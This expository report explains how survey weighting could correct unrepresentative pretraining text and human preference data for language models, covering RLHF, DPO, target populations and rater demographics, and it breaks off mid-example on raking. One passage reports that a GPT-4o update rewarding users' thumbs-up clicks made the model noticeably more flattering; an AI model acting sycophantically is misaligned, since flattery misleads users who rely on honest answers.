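# Survey weighting for unrepresentative pretraining and preference data

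## How survey weights work and where they could enter model training

Survey weighting is a family of statistical methods for correcting a sample that doesn't match the population it should represent. Pollsters and statistical offices count the answers of underrepresented people more heavily and those of overrepresented people less. Large language models also learn from samples, including text that people put on the web and judgments that paid workers and users make about the models' responses. Neither is a random sample of the public that the models serve. Statisticians know a good deal about such samples, but they designed their methods for questionnaires, and model training differs in important ways.

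Suppose a developer pays a pool of 1,000 raters to compare chatbot responses and wants their judgments to represent the adults of one country, the target population. People under 35 make up 70% of the pool but only 40% of the target population. When the raters compare a blunt answer with a tactful one, 70% of the younger raters and 30% of the older ones prefer the blunt answer. That is 490 younger and 90 older raters, or 58% of the pool.

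The weight for each group is its share of the population divided by its share of the pool:

$$w_g = \frac{P_g}{p_g}$$

Younger raters get a weight of 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57, and older raters get 0.60/0.30, or 2. To estimate the population's preference, the developer adds up the weights of everyone who chose the blunt answer and divides by the sum of all the weights. The 490 younger raters who chose it count as 280 and the 90 older raters count as 180, which gives 460 out of 1,000. Weighting therefore lowers the estimate from 58% to 46%, so the blunt answer no longer has majority support.

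Statisticians call this post-stratification. It requires dividing the whole population into non-overlapping groups, called cells. Kolenikov (2016) complains in *Post-stratification or non-response adjustment?* that people misuse the term most of the time, usually for raking, which matches the sample to the population one trait at a time. The weights depend only on who is in the sample, not on what they answered, so one set of weights can serve many questions, as Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) point out in *balance*. This is convenient here because a single pool of raters may judge responses to thousands of prompts.

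### The condition behind the weights

Weighting corrects the size of each group. It does nothing about who, within a group, ended up in the pool. Write $m_g$ for the share of group $g$ in the pool that prefers the blunt answer, and $\mu_g$ for the same share among everyone in that group of the population. The weighted estimate is $\sum_g P_g m_g$ and the true figure is $\sum_g P_g \mu_g$, so the error is

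$$\sum_g P_g\,(m_g - \mu_g)$$

Except by chance, the error disappears only if, within each age group, people in the pool answer like people outside it. Survey statisticians call this assumption "missing at random".

That is a strong assumption. Suppose the older people who sign up for online rating work are unusually likely to prefer tactful answers, and that half of all older people in the country prefer the blunt answer. The true figure is then 58%, the same as the unweighted estimate, so weighting introduced the error. Researchers couldn't detect this error from the pool's data, because it includes no answers from people who never signed up.

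The standard cautionary example, which Sarig and colleagues describe, is the 1936 poll by the American magazine *Literary Digest*. The magazine approached 10 million people, got about 2.4 million replies, and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt won easily. Its mailing lists leaned towards richer voters, and weights might have helped with that. But later research suggests that most of the error arose because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to mail back the ballot. If that was true among rich and poor alike, weighting by income would not have removed this error.

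The second requirement, which statisticians call positivity, is that every group in the population must have some chance of entering the sample. Weighting cannot make a survey of people in the United States represent Canadians, because the survey has no Canadian answers to weight.

### Two stages of training

In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, a model learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The developer adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token in the training text. In survey terms, this is an unweighted mean over whatever text the developer holds. Someone who wrote a thousand forum posts counts roughly a thousand times as much as someone who wrote one, and someone who never posts does not count at all. The developer could apply weights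 by scaling the loss on some documents or by changing the mixture proportions, which are the shares of training text from each source or group.

Post-training is everything after pretraining. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers. Many then turn to preference data because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people find it much easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an ideal one. A rater reads a prompt $x$ and two responses, and picks a winner $y_w$ over a loser $y_l$. On some interfaces, raters also record how strong their preference is. According to Lambert's textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers who collected such ratings on an eight-point scale still reduced them to a win or loss for training.

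The comparisons then train a reward model. This is typically a language model whose final layer the developer has replaced, so that it outputs a single score $r(x, y)$ for a response. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability that a rater prefers one response depends only on how far its score exceeds the other's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximising the sum of the logarithms of those choices' probabilities. A rater's weight would multiply that rater's terms in the sum.

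For a single pair of responses that many people judge, the best-fitting lead is the logarithm of the odds. In the example, the raw pool gives the blunt answer a lead of log(58/42), or 0.32. The weighted pool gives it a lead of log(46/54), or −0.16, so the reward model learns to score the tactful answer higher. Neither lead describes either age group, since the younger raters alone would yield 0.85 and the older raters −0.85. The standard formula can't represent this disagreement because, as Liu and colleagues note, it assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism. They warn that ignoring the differences can produce models that fit the intended population poorly.

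Finally, the developer trains the language model with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that the reward model scores highly more likely. A penalty keeps the trained model close to a reference model, usually the one produced by fine-tuning. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model by a piece of algebra. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the same for the reference model. Under the penalised objective, the best possible model is

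$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so that term cancels. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

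$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The loss on each comparison falls as the probability of the preferred response grows, relative to its starting value, by more than the probability of the rejected response does. The developer averages the loss over all comparisons, and here too a weight would multiply each comparison's loss.

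### Where training departs from a survey

Pollsters choose whom to approach and ask respondents their age, but nobody sampled or questioned the writers of web text. European law requires OpenAI to publish an account of its training data. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, from sources that include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pages that OpenAI's own crawler gathered between about 2013 and May 2026. OpenAI describes the kinds of site (research repositories, government resources, community sites) and the languages, with "strong English coverage", but not the people who wrote the text, so the pool share $p_g$, the denominator of the weight formula, is unknown. OpenAI also trained the model on the output of its earlier models, so some of the text has no human writer.

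Raters can at least answer questions about themselves, but one rater may supply hundreds of comparisons, while a survey respondent usually answers each question once. Lambert puts the price of a human comparison at around $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one. At those prices, the contract would buy roughly 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons, or 100 to 1,000 per person on average if 500 people did the work.

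So a developer has to decide whether to weight people or comparisons. If each younger rater in the pool of 700 younger and 300 older raters makes 100 comparisons and each older rater makes 300, weights of 0.57 and 2 on every comparison would give younger people 18% of the total weight instead of the intended 40%. Dividing each rater's weight by the number of comparisons they made corrects the shares, but it does not add independent raters. A thousand judgments from one rater are mostly evidence about that rater's taste, and an analyst who treats them as a thousand independent answers will be far too confident in the result.

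The biggest departure from survey practice is that training produces a model, not an average. A weight moves a survey average by an amount that anyone can check, whereas training can turn a modest majority into near-uniform behaviour. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give the blunt and the tactful answer, and $\beta$ is 0.1. By the formula for the best possible model, the raw pool's lead of 0.32 multiplies the odds of bluntness by about 25, so the trained model picks the blunt answer 96% of the time. With the weighted data, it does so 17% of the time. Weighting shifts the average by 12 points and, if training reaches the optimum, shifts the model's behaviour by almost 80 points.

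Changes to training can also affect responses outside the cases the developer targeted. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of filling metaphors with goblins and gremlins to a reward applied only when training a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. Giving some raters' comparisons more weight could likewise change a model's answers on subjects that those raters never judged.

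### How much developers still use human comparisons

Weighting raters can affect training only where humans provide the ratings. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, the reward came entirely from human comparisons. Developers now have several substitutes. The cheapest is AI feedback, in which a language model makes the comparisons, at a cost that Lambert puts at less than one cent per judgment. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI feedback has less noise and more bias. Little bias in this sense does not mean that the raters are representative, since professional raters may judge carefully and still be mostly young.

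Written rules are another substitute. Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model chooses between two responses according to a principle from a written list. Rubrics are more specific. Each rubric lists criteria for a particular prompt, and a model grades responses against them. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision in domains where answers can't be checked automatically. Where they can be, as with sums or computer programs, developers can reward correct answers directly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes such rewards as cheaper and less subjective than rubrics.

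Developers disclose little about the mixture. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that post-training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution and that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but it gives no proportions. The passage on training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers reinforcement learning and written policies but does not mention human comparisons, which is weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped using them. A year earlier, OpenAI described a mixture of reward signals in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explaining that an update to its GPT-4o model had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, and the model became noticeably more flattering. The balance between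 signals can therefore matter more than how people are weighted within any one of them.

Published recipes suggest that human comparisons make up a smaller share of post-training than before. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a shift from the single InstructGPT pipeline to recipes in which developers train specialist models, for example in mathematics or coding, and merge their skills into one general model. Much of that training uses answers that can be checked. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra follows this pattern, but the company has used a mix of purchased human preferences and AI feedback for other recent Nemotron models. Lambert also reports that the industry often sees human data as a major competitive advantage.

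Rater weights are therefore most relevant to tone, values and contested subjects, where people disagree and no test settles the matter. They should play no part in deciding whether a program runs. Where an AI judge or a constitution has replaced the raters, weights could enter only at an earlier stage, through the human data that trained the judge or through a consultation on what the rules should contain. It is unclear how much of a current model's behaviour weights could still affect because, as Lambert writes, the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

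## Choosing the population that the data should represent

A developer has to choose the target population before computing any weights, and that choice can reverse the result. In the earlier example, 70% of the raters but only 40% of all adults were under 35, and weighting to all adults put support for the blunt answer at 46%. Suppose that 60% of the chatbot's users are under 35. To represent users, the developer gives each younger rater a weight of 0.60/0.70, or about 0.86, and each older rater a weight of 0.40/0.30, or about 1.33. The 490 younger raters who chose the blunt answer then count as 420 and the 90 older ones as 120, so support is 54% instead of 46%.

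Both calculations are correct and use the same raters and answers. The share of younger people differs by 20 points between the targets, and support differs by 40 points between the age groups (70% against 30%), so the estimate moves by 0.20 × 40, or 8 points. Training can widen this gap. Under the earlier assumptions, the best possible model picks the blunt answer 83% of the time with user weights and 17% with all-adult weights.

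In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) calls the question of whose views count "standing". Baum argues that designers can't leave this question to the people they consult, because somebody must first decide whom to consult. For example, women in the United States gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

If a developer does not choose a target population, recruitment determines whom the data represent. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that about 40 contractors supplied the judgments for InstructGPT, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and for most of the project OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees. The paper does not claim that these were the right people to ask.

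### From current users to the whole world

Current users are the easiest group to reach, and the results affect them directly. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports interviews with Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. Anthropic chose users on the grounds that people who already use AI have begun to develop a sense of what it might do for them. Current users seem to be the right population for questions such as how long answers should be, because people who never use a chatbot have little stake in them.

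The case for weighting data to represent a model's users is less convincing when the model's behaviour affects other people. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its occupants. They may want to go fast, while almost everyone else would benefit from a slower car that pollutes less. A chatbot that helps a user write to a neighbour, or about one, raises the same problem. Targeting users is also somewhat circular, since people who dislike a model's answers tend to leave, which removes their views from the target. A developer who counts conversations instead of people gives heavy users more influence.

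Opinion polls usually aim to represent all adults in one country, and several AI projects have borrowed this target. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how researchers drew a model's list of principles from a representative sample of US adults. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* reports on a consultation with OpenAI that relied on 1,000 demographically representative Americans. HUMAINE, an evaluation of chatbots by human raters, also uses national totals as its target, and a study that picks raters by sortition, a kind of lottery, uses US totals. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), describes a later Anthropic survey of 51,993 Americans that was not limited to Anthropic's users. It included people who had never used AI and used census benchmarks for age, sex, education and race.

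A national target is practical because official totals exist and a country's residents share laws and a government through which they can object to what a developer does. But a US target leaves out most users of a product used around the world. A developer can use several national targets instead. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a preference dataset from the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy, with subsets of raters that match each country on age, gender and ethnicity to within 5 or 10%. The developer still has to decide how much each country should count in a single model. The dataset also leaves out children, as any adult target does, and Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15.

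Speakers of a language are a natural target when the question is how much effort each language deserves. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2021) defines the demand for technology in a language with $n_l$ speakers by a formula with one adjustable number, $\tau$:

$$d_l \propto n_l^{\tau}$$

Setting $\tau = 1$ counts every speaker equally, while $\tau = 0$ gives equal weight to each of the world's roughly 6,500 languages. A language with 100 million speakers gets 100 times the weight of one with a million at $\tau = 1$, ten times the weight at $\tau = 0.5$, and the same weight at $\tau = 0$. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022), a study of Indian languages, uses $\tau = 1$ because it aims to measure the benefit to all speakers. Someone mainly concerned with the survival of small languages would choose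 a lower value.

Developers currently follow neither principle closely. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) finds that, among languages with at least one language model, a language with ten times as many speakers tends to have only about twice as many models (the number of models scales with the number of speakers to the power of about 0.31). Language is a poor guide to values, however. English speakers in Lagos, Delhi and Dallas may want quite different answers on religion or the family, so developers who set a target for the amount of English must still decide which English speakers the data should represent.

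Many writers on AI ethics want to include everyone a system affects. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) holds that a system works well when it responds to the needs of users and society, under principles produced by a fair process. Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argues that telling a model to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives too little guidance when several parties have a claim on what it does.

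Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine whether affected people or experts should decide a model's values. They find that the most promising argument for letting affected people decide is based on coercion. Suppose that an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because of values that its owner doesn't share. This isn't coercion if the owner can easily use another assistant or go to the shop, but it arguably is if that assistant has become the standard way to shop. The case for giving people a say therefore grows with a product's market power. However, this argument covers only users who have nowhere else to go, not the neighbour in the previous example. Including bystanders requires an argument from harm, like Baum's about pollution.

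No agency counts "everyone affected", so the developer has no $P_g$ to put in the formula. Future generations, who may have the most at stake, can't answer a questionnaire. It also isn't obvious that affected people should count equally. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* suggests giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group. The weights would then differ from prompt to prompt, and the developer would have to judge how large each group's stake is.

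Choosing the world population as the target avoids having to draw a boundary, at least among people now alive. Baum cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humankind would want if people were better informed, since its programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) distinguishes local alignment, with the will of some part of humanity, from global alignment, with the will of all of it. OpenAI, whose stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, took a first step towards consulting it by asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank chatbot responses (*Collective alignment*, 2025). About a third lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people, so a world target would give each of them a weight of about one-eighth. Everyone in the pool could read English,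 so weighting cannot make it represent the billions of people who can't.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects to a company setting one standard for a global audience, which it calls "private, unaccountable sovereignty", and suggests adapting outputs to users' different preferences. OpenAI also doubts that any single set of behaviours will suit everyone. Weighting data to represent the world's population seems most defensible for limits that a model observes everywhere. Where a default can vary by place, the developer doesn't need to combine conflicting preferences into a global average.

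### Weighting a survey to AI users

In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 US adults from the online panel Prolific in June 2026, all of whom had used an AI assistant in the past month. Researchers usually weight such panels to census totals for all adults, but Zou argues that doing so here would have introduced bias. AI use rises with education and falls with age, so all-adult targets would give large weights to older and less educated users, who would then represent people of the same age and education who don't use AI at all.

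There was no ready-made count of AI users by age and education, so Zou built one from two sources. The American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs, gives the number of adults $N(a,e)$ in each combination of age band $a$ and education band $e$. The Pew Research Center publishes the share of people who use AI in each age band and, separately, at each level of education, but Zou needed a rate $r(a,e)$ for every combination. To get it, Zou used iterative proportional fitting, which adjusts a table of rates until its averages by age match Pew's, then until its averages by education do, and repeats the two steps until both match. The estimated number of users in a cell is then

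$$U(a,e) = N(a,e)\, r(a,e)$$

A cell of 10 million adults with 30% adoption contributes 3 million users, as does a cell of 5 million with 60%. Zou divided each cell's users by the total number of users to get its share, then added up the shares to get the age and education targets for raking the survey. A second version added industry, using adoption rates by sector from another survey.

The table compares the results. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision.

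| Weighting in Zou's survey | ChatGPT is main assistant | Gemini is main assistant | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 24.6% | 1,999 |
| AI users, by age and education | 58.2% | 25.4% | about 1,800 |
| AI users, by age, education and industry | 58.0% | 25.2% | about 1,320 |
| AI users, with inferred income and employment | 55.5% | 27.3% | about 890 |
| All adults | 52.0% | 30.5% | about 620 |

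Switching the target from users to all adults lowered ChatGPT's share by six points and reduced the effective sample size by about two-thirds. Zou concludes that the choice of population matters far more than the mechanics of weighting. The survey can't show which figures are most accurate because it has no outside measure of market share, and the first two user-weighted versions agree partly because they share age and education targets. The Pew publication that Zou cites is from 2025, a year before the survey. But the objection to all-adult weights doesn't depend on the exact adoption rates, because everyone in the sample was a user and no weights could make it represent non-users.

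A developer who wants to represent all adults has to recruit people who don't use AI. They can compare two responses as well as anyone else. Some preference datasets include them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) has 1,500 participants, of whom 1,162 had used a language model directly, 259 had not and 79 were unsure. With only 259 such people, many combinations of age, education and country will contain few or no non-users.

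### Which count, and from which date

Naming a country doesn't fully specify the target population, because official counts of the same country differ. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, measured how much this matters for a million synthetic personas that Nvidia designed to reflect the population of South Korea and released in April 2026. A synthetic persona is a profile of a fictitious person, which researchers give to a language model so that it answers as that person might.

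Song and Hong divided the personas into 204 cells by sex, age group and province and compared each cell's share $q(c)$ with its official share $p(c)$. Their measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |q(c) - p(c)|$$

It is the largest error in the share of any group made by combining cells. It is 30 percentage points between the example pool and all adults.

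The personas differed from South Korea's resident register for April 2026 by at most 1.81 points, and from the 2024 census count of Korean nationals by at most 0.56 points. The register counts people at their registered address and includes nationals who live abroad, while the census counts those who usually live in the country. Using a version of the census that also includes foreign residents raised the largest difference from 0.56 to 1.42 points.

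The distance between the personas and the register also depended on the register's date, ranging from 0.75 to 2.22 points across 19 editions between April 2023 and April 2026. The register's distribution moved by 1.60 points in the 15 months to April 2026, more than twice the smallest of those distances. The share of personas aged 70 and over was 1.13 points below the share in the April 2026 register but almost exactly matched the share in the January 2025 one. An auditor with only the April 2026 figures might have attributed that gap to Nvidia's method, when it arose because the population had aged.

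Raking afterwards to the April 2026 totals for sex, age and province cut the mismatch from 1.81 to 0.73 points. Post-stratification reduced it to zero by construction and needed only mild weights, from 0.87 to 1.24. It worked because every cell contained at least 246 personas. When Song and Hong used single years of age, 25 cells were empty, so positivity failed.

These errors are small compared with the 30 points in the example, and a developer whose raters are mostly young has more urgent problems than which edition of the census to use. Matching the demographics also would not correct unrealistic simulated answers. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that synthetic survey respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal.

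The population of AI users probably changes faster than any national population because, according to Zou, adoption is still rising and broadening. Opinions change too, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests periodically asking affected populations again as attitudes and laws develop. A trained model continues to reflect the survey weights used in its training until the developer retrains it.

### Four possible targets for web text

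When weighting raters, the developer knows that the unit is a person, but web text has no obvious unit. Suppose a blogger from Manchester writes in English about Lagos, and most of the blog's readers are American. The post counts as British if the data should represent writers, American if it should represent readers, and Nigerian if it should represent the people written about. If the data should represent speakers of each language, the post counts towards English speakers, whatever their country.

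Each target population serves a different purpose. Weighting by writers would reduce the influence that people who post constantly have on the model. Weighting by readers would make the training text resemble what people read, so a popular news story would count for more than a page that nobody visits. Speakers matter for fluency, and the demand formula above is based on them. The people written about matter for describing people fairly, since a model could learn about Nigerians mostly from what foreigners write.

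A census can't directly supply targets for the writers of text, its readers, the speakers of each language or the people written about. It counts residents, most of whom have published little or nothing, while the writers of web text include dead authors, organisations, anonymous accounts and now language models. It doesn't record what people read. Some censuses include a question about language, but the answers don't show how much people write in each language or how bilingual people divide their time between two. A census could show how many people belong to a group that is written about, but not how much text there should be about them, and doubling that text wouldn't make it more accurate. To use census shares, a developer would have to link them to text through further assumptions, such as an equal share of tokens for every adult, which may be a reasonable ideal of equality but can't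 be derived from census data.

### Religion, politics and other traits without official totals

Developers must also choose which traits of the target population the data should match, based on the question at hand. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, point out that people use "representative" for anything from a typical example to a proportional miniature of the population, and that no sample can be a miniature in every respect. It would have to match the population on every trait and every combination of traits, including ones that nobody has measured.

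On contested subjects, the characteristics to weight on often include religion and politics, for which official population totals may not exist. The US census does not collect data on religion. Election results cover only people who voted, and many people belong to no party. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* acknowledges that its balanced subsets do not account for political leaning or education.

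One substitute is a high-quality survey that asks about the missing trait. Its totals are estimates, but the effect of an error is easy to calculate. If the true share of religious people is 5 points higher than the target and religious raters differ from the others by 40 points on some question, the weighted result is off by 2 points. The developer can repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible totals and check whether the same answer still has a majority.

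A riskier substitute is to infer the totals from other traits. Zou tried this for income and employment by assuming that neither is related to AI use among people of the same age and education. Zou could not test this assumption with the data. The resulting weights moved the main estimates by an average of 1.6 points and halved the effective sample size, and Zou did not adopt them. The equivalent for politics would be to assume that party is unrelated to AI use among people of the same age and education, which is just as hard to check without asking them.

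### Questions that public opinion should not settle

The discussion so far assumes that the right answer depends on what people prefer, which isn't true of the safe dose of a drug or the correctness of a program. Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about majority voting, shows when a majority is likely to get such questions wrong. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, because most people believe some medical myth, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and a larger or more representative pool only makes it more likely to be wrong. Steingrüber and Baum observe that defenders of expertise can also use the theorem, by letting only experts vote.

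Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that aggregated preferences are the wrong target for alignment in general. They want every model to meet a fixed floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room above it for differences in language, conventions and legitimate trade-offs between values. Lawfulness fits awkwardly in a universal floor because laws differ between countries. But separating the floor from what lies above it is useful for weighting, because one response often involves both. The survival rate for a cancer is a matter of evidence, while how bluntly to tell a patient is a matter of preference, and a representative pool can help only with the second.

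Values can also be a reason to overrule a majority. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences as evidence about how a model should behave but not as the final standard, since preferences can be prejudiced or ill-informed. OpenAI took a similar approach in its consultation. The crowd's rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying the company's published rules, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes implied by the crowd's answers, deferred others, and rejected some on principle or because they were impractical. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the same participants' views into criteria for scoring responses. They warn that a higher score is not always better, because the criteria reflect the crowd's biases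 and may conflict with principles such as safety.

This could tempt a developer to declare any unwelcome majority mistaken. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgment with public input, and one arrangement they describe divides the cases between the two. If the developer sorts the prompts before seeing the raters' answers, it is harder to reclassify a question because of those answers.

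### What to record

Song and Hong ask the providers of persona data to disclose the source, date and population definition of the official statistics they use, and to explain how they assigned people to combinations of traits. A developer who weights preference data should record at least as much. An entry might read: "People aged 18 and over who usually live in the United States, citizens or not, from the 2024 American Community Survey; weights on age, education and region; equal total weight per person; applied to prompts about tone and contested values, not to medicine or code."

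The developer should also record why they chose this population and whom it leaves out, such as children, residents of other countries and people the recruiters could not reach. If a total is an estimate, the developer should note its source and plausible range. For web text, the record must specify whether the shares refer to writers, readers, speakers or people written about, and whether the unit is a person, a document or a token. It also helps to keep the results for at least one rejected target population. If the majority view among users is the opposite of the majority view among all adults, the developer should record who chose between the two populations and whether they had seen the results before choosing.

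## Computing weights for a pool of raters

A developer can weight only on traits that raters have reported, so the work begins with a questionnaire. A trait is worth asking about if it is related both to who joins the pool and to how they answer. Weighting on a trait that lacks either relationship makes the weights more uneven without improving accuracy. Standard demographic traits can be unrelated to how raters answer. Song and Hong cite a simulation of Korean election polls in which weights for region, sex and age alone barely reduced the systematic error. A developer who leaves education, religion or politics out of the questionnaire may be unable to ask about them later.

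Public datasets vary in what they record about their raters. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) compares the raters in eight of them. All eight have figures for men and women, but two have none for ethnicity, which rules out weighting those two by ethnicity.

### PRISM's raters and the US population

PRISM records more about its raters than most datasets do. In November and December 2023, its researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. Participants first completed a survey about themselves and how they wanted AI to behave. Most of them (1,396) then talked to language models, usually in six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant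 rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

When a rater gives two answers to the same message different scores, that counts as a comparison. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) extracted 57,750 comparisons this way from 1,394 raters, about 41 per person.

The survey asked about age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, country of birth and country of residence, but not income or politics. Participants were born in 75 countries, but almost half came from the UK and the US because PRISM includes a "census-representative" sample from each. Despite the label, these two samples had quotas only for age, gender and ethnicity, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study of personalised models.

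The table compares all of PRISM's raters with US adults. The population figures come from *Chain of Alignment* (2024), which describes a project to align a model with public opinion. The last column lists the weights each group would need if the developer adjusted for that trait alone.

| Group | PRISM raters | US adults | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | 19.8% | 15% | 0.76 |
| Aged 25–34 | 30.3% | 17% | 0.56 |
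| Aged 35–44 | 15.8% | 16% | 1.01 |
| Aged 45–54 | 13.9% | 15% | 1.08 |
| Aged 55 and over | 20.2% | 37% | 1.83 |
| White | 64.6% | 58% | 0.90 |
| Black | 8.1% | 12% | 1.48 |
| Hispanic | 8.1% | 19% | 2.35 |
| Asian | 6.3% | 6% | 0.95 |

These gaps show what a developer would have to correct to use all of PRISM for a US target, as Sana and colleagues did. They aren't a failure of PRISM, because nobody designed the whole dataset to resemble the United States. The US sample alone was closer to the US population but still had too many white and middle-aged people.

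A pool that matches the population on some traits can still be badly skewed on others. The participants in *Chain of Alignment* matched US adults fairly well on gender, age and political party, but only 6% were Hispanic, compared with 19% of the population, and 31% were Protestant, compared with 46%. They were also more optimistic about AI than the public, which could directly affect how they judge a chatbot.

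### Matching categories and handling missing answers

The pool and the population figures must use the same categories, because a difference in wording can reverse an adjustment. In PRISM, 42.5% of raters have a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, and another 15.7% attended university without finishing. *Chain of Alignment* puts 45% of US adults in the category "College/Bachelors degree". If that means people with a bachelor's degree, PRISM has slightly too few of them, so they need a weight of 1.06. If it also includes people who left without a degree, PRISM has too many (58.2%), so they need a weight of 0.77. The safest approach is to copy the question from the official survey that will supply the population totals.

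No standard list of ethnicities or religions suits people from 75 countries, so PRISM let participants describe themselves. They gave 264 different descriptions of ethnicity and 137 of religion. GPT-4 Turbo sorted these into groups but made mistakes, such as classifying someone who wrote "american" as white. Two researchers then checked the labels independently, agreed on 94% for ethnicity and 96% for religion, and settled the rest by discussion. To compare the US sample with the census, PRISM also had to merge Hispanic participants with "Other", because over 91% of people in the census category "Other" are Hispanic.

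It is also worth asking raters for facts the recruitment platform already has. Prolific's records were supposed to limit PRISM to people living in their country of birth, yet 179 participants (12%) gave different countries of birth and residence in the survey.

Some raters will decline to answer demographic questions. In PRISM, only one person withheld their age, but 59 have no recorded religion and 86 have no recorded ethnicity, including some whose descriptions the researchers couldn't classify. A census has no matching category for them. The simplest solution is to drop them, and *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* describes doing so before comparing the two national samples with census data. The researchers also dropped non-binary participants because the census figures had no such category. This is a serious drawback, since it removes a whole group from data that are meant to be representative.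 Sana and colleagues instead set no quota for "Other" or "Prefer not to say", so raters who chose those answers could still take part.

The software that Sarig and colleagues describe treats a missing answer as its own category, which needs a target share. Suppose that 5% of raters don't report their education and that 35% of the population has a degree. The developer can keep the non-reporters at 5% and divide the other 95% in the population's proportions, giving 33.25% with a degree and 61.75% without. This is right if the non-reporters have the same mix of education as the population. The choice of method matters little with so few missing answers, because the true share of graduates in the weighted pool can only range from 33.25%, if none of the non-reporters has a degree, to 38.25%, if all of them do.

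### Raking, round by round

Suppose a developer has 1,000 raters, all of whom reported their age and education. There are 400 young raters with a degree and 200 without, and 250 older raters with a degree and 150 without. So 60% of the pool is young and 65% has a degree, compared with 40% and 35% of the target population. The developer doesn't know what share of the target population is both young and has a degree.

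Raking needs only these two margins. Every rater starts with a weight of 1. The developer takes one trait at a time and multiplies the weight of everyone in a category by

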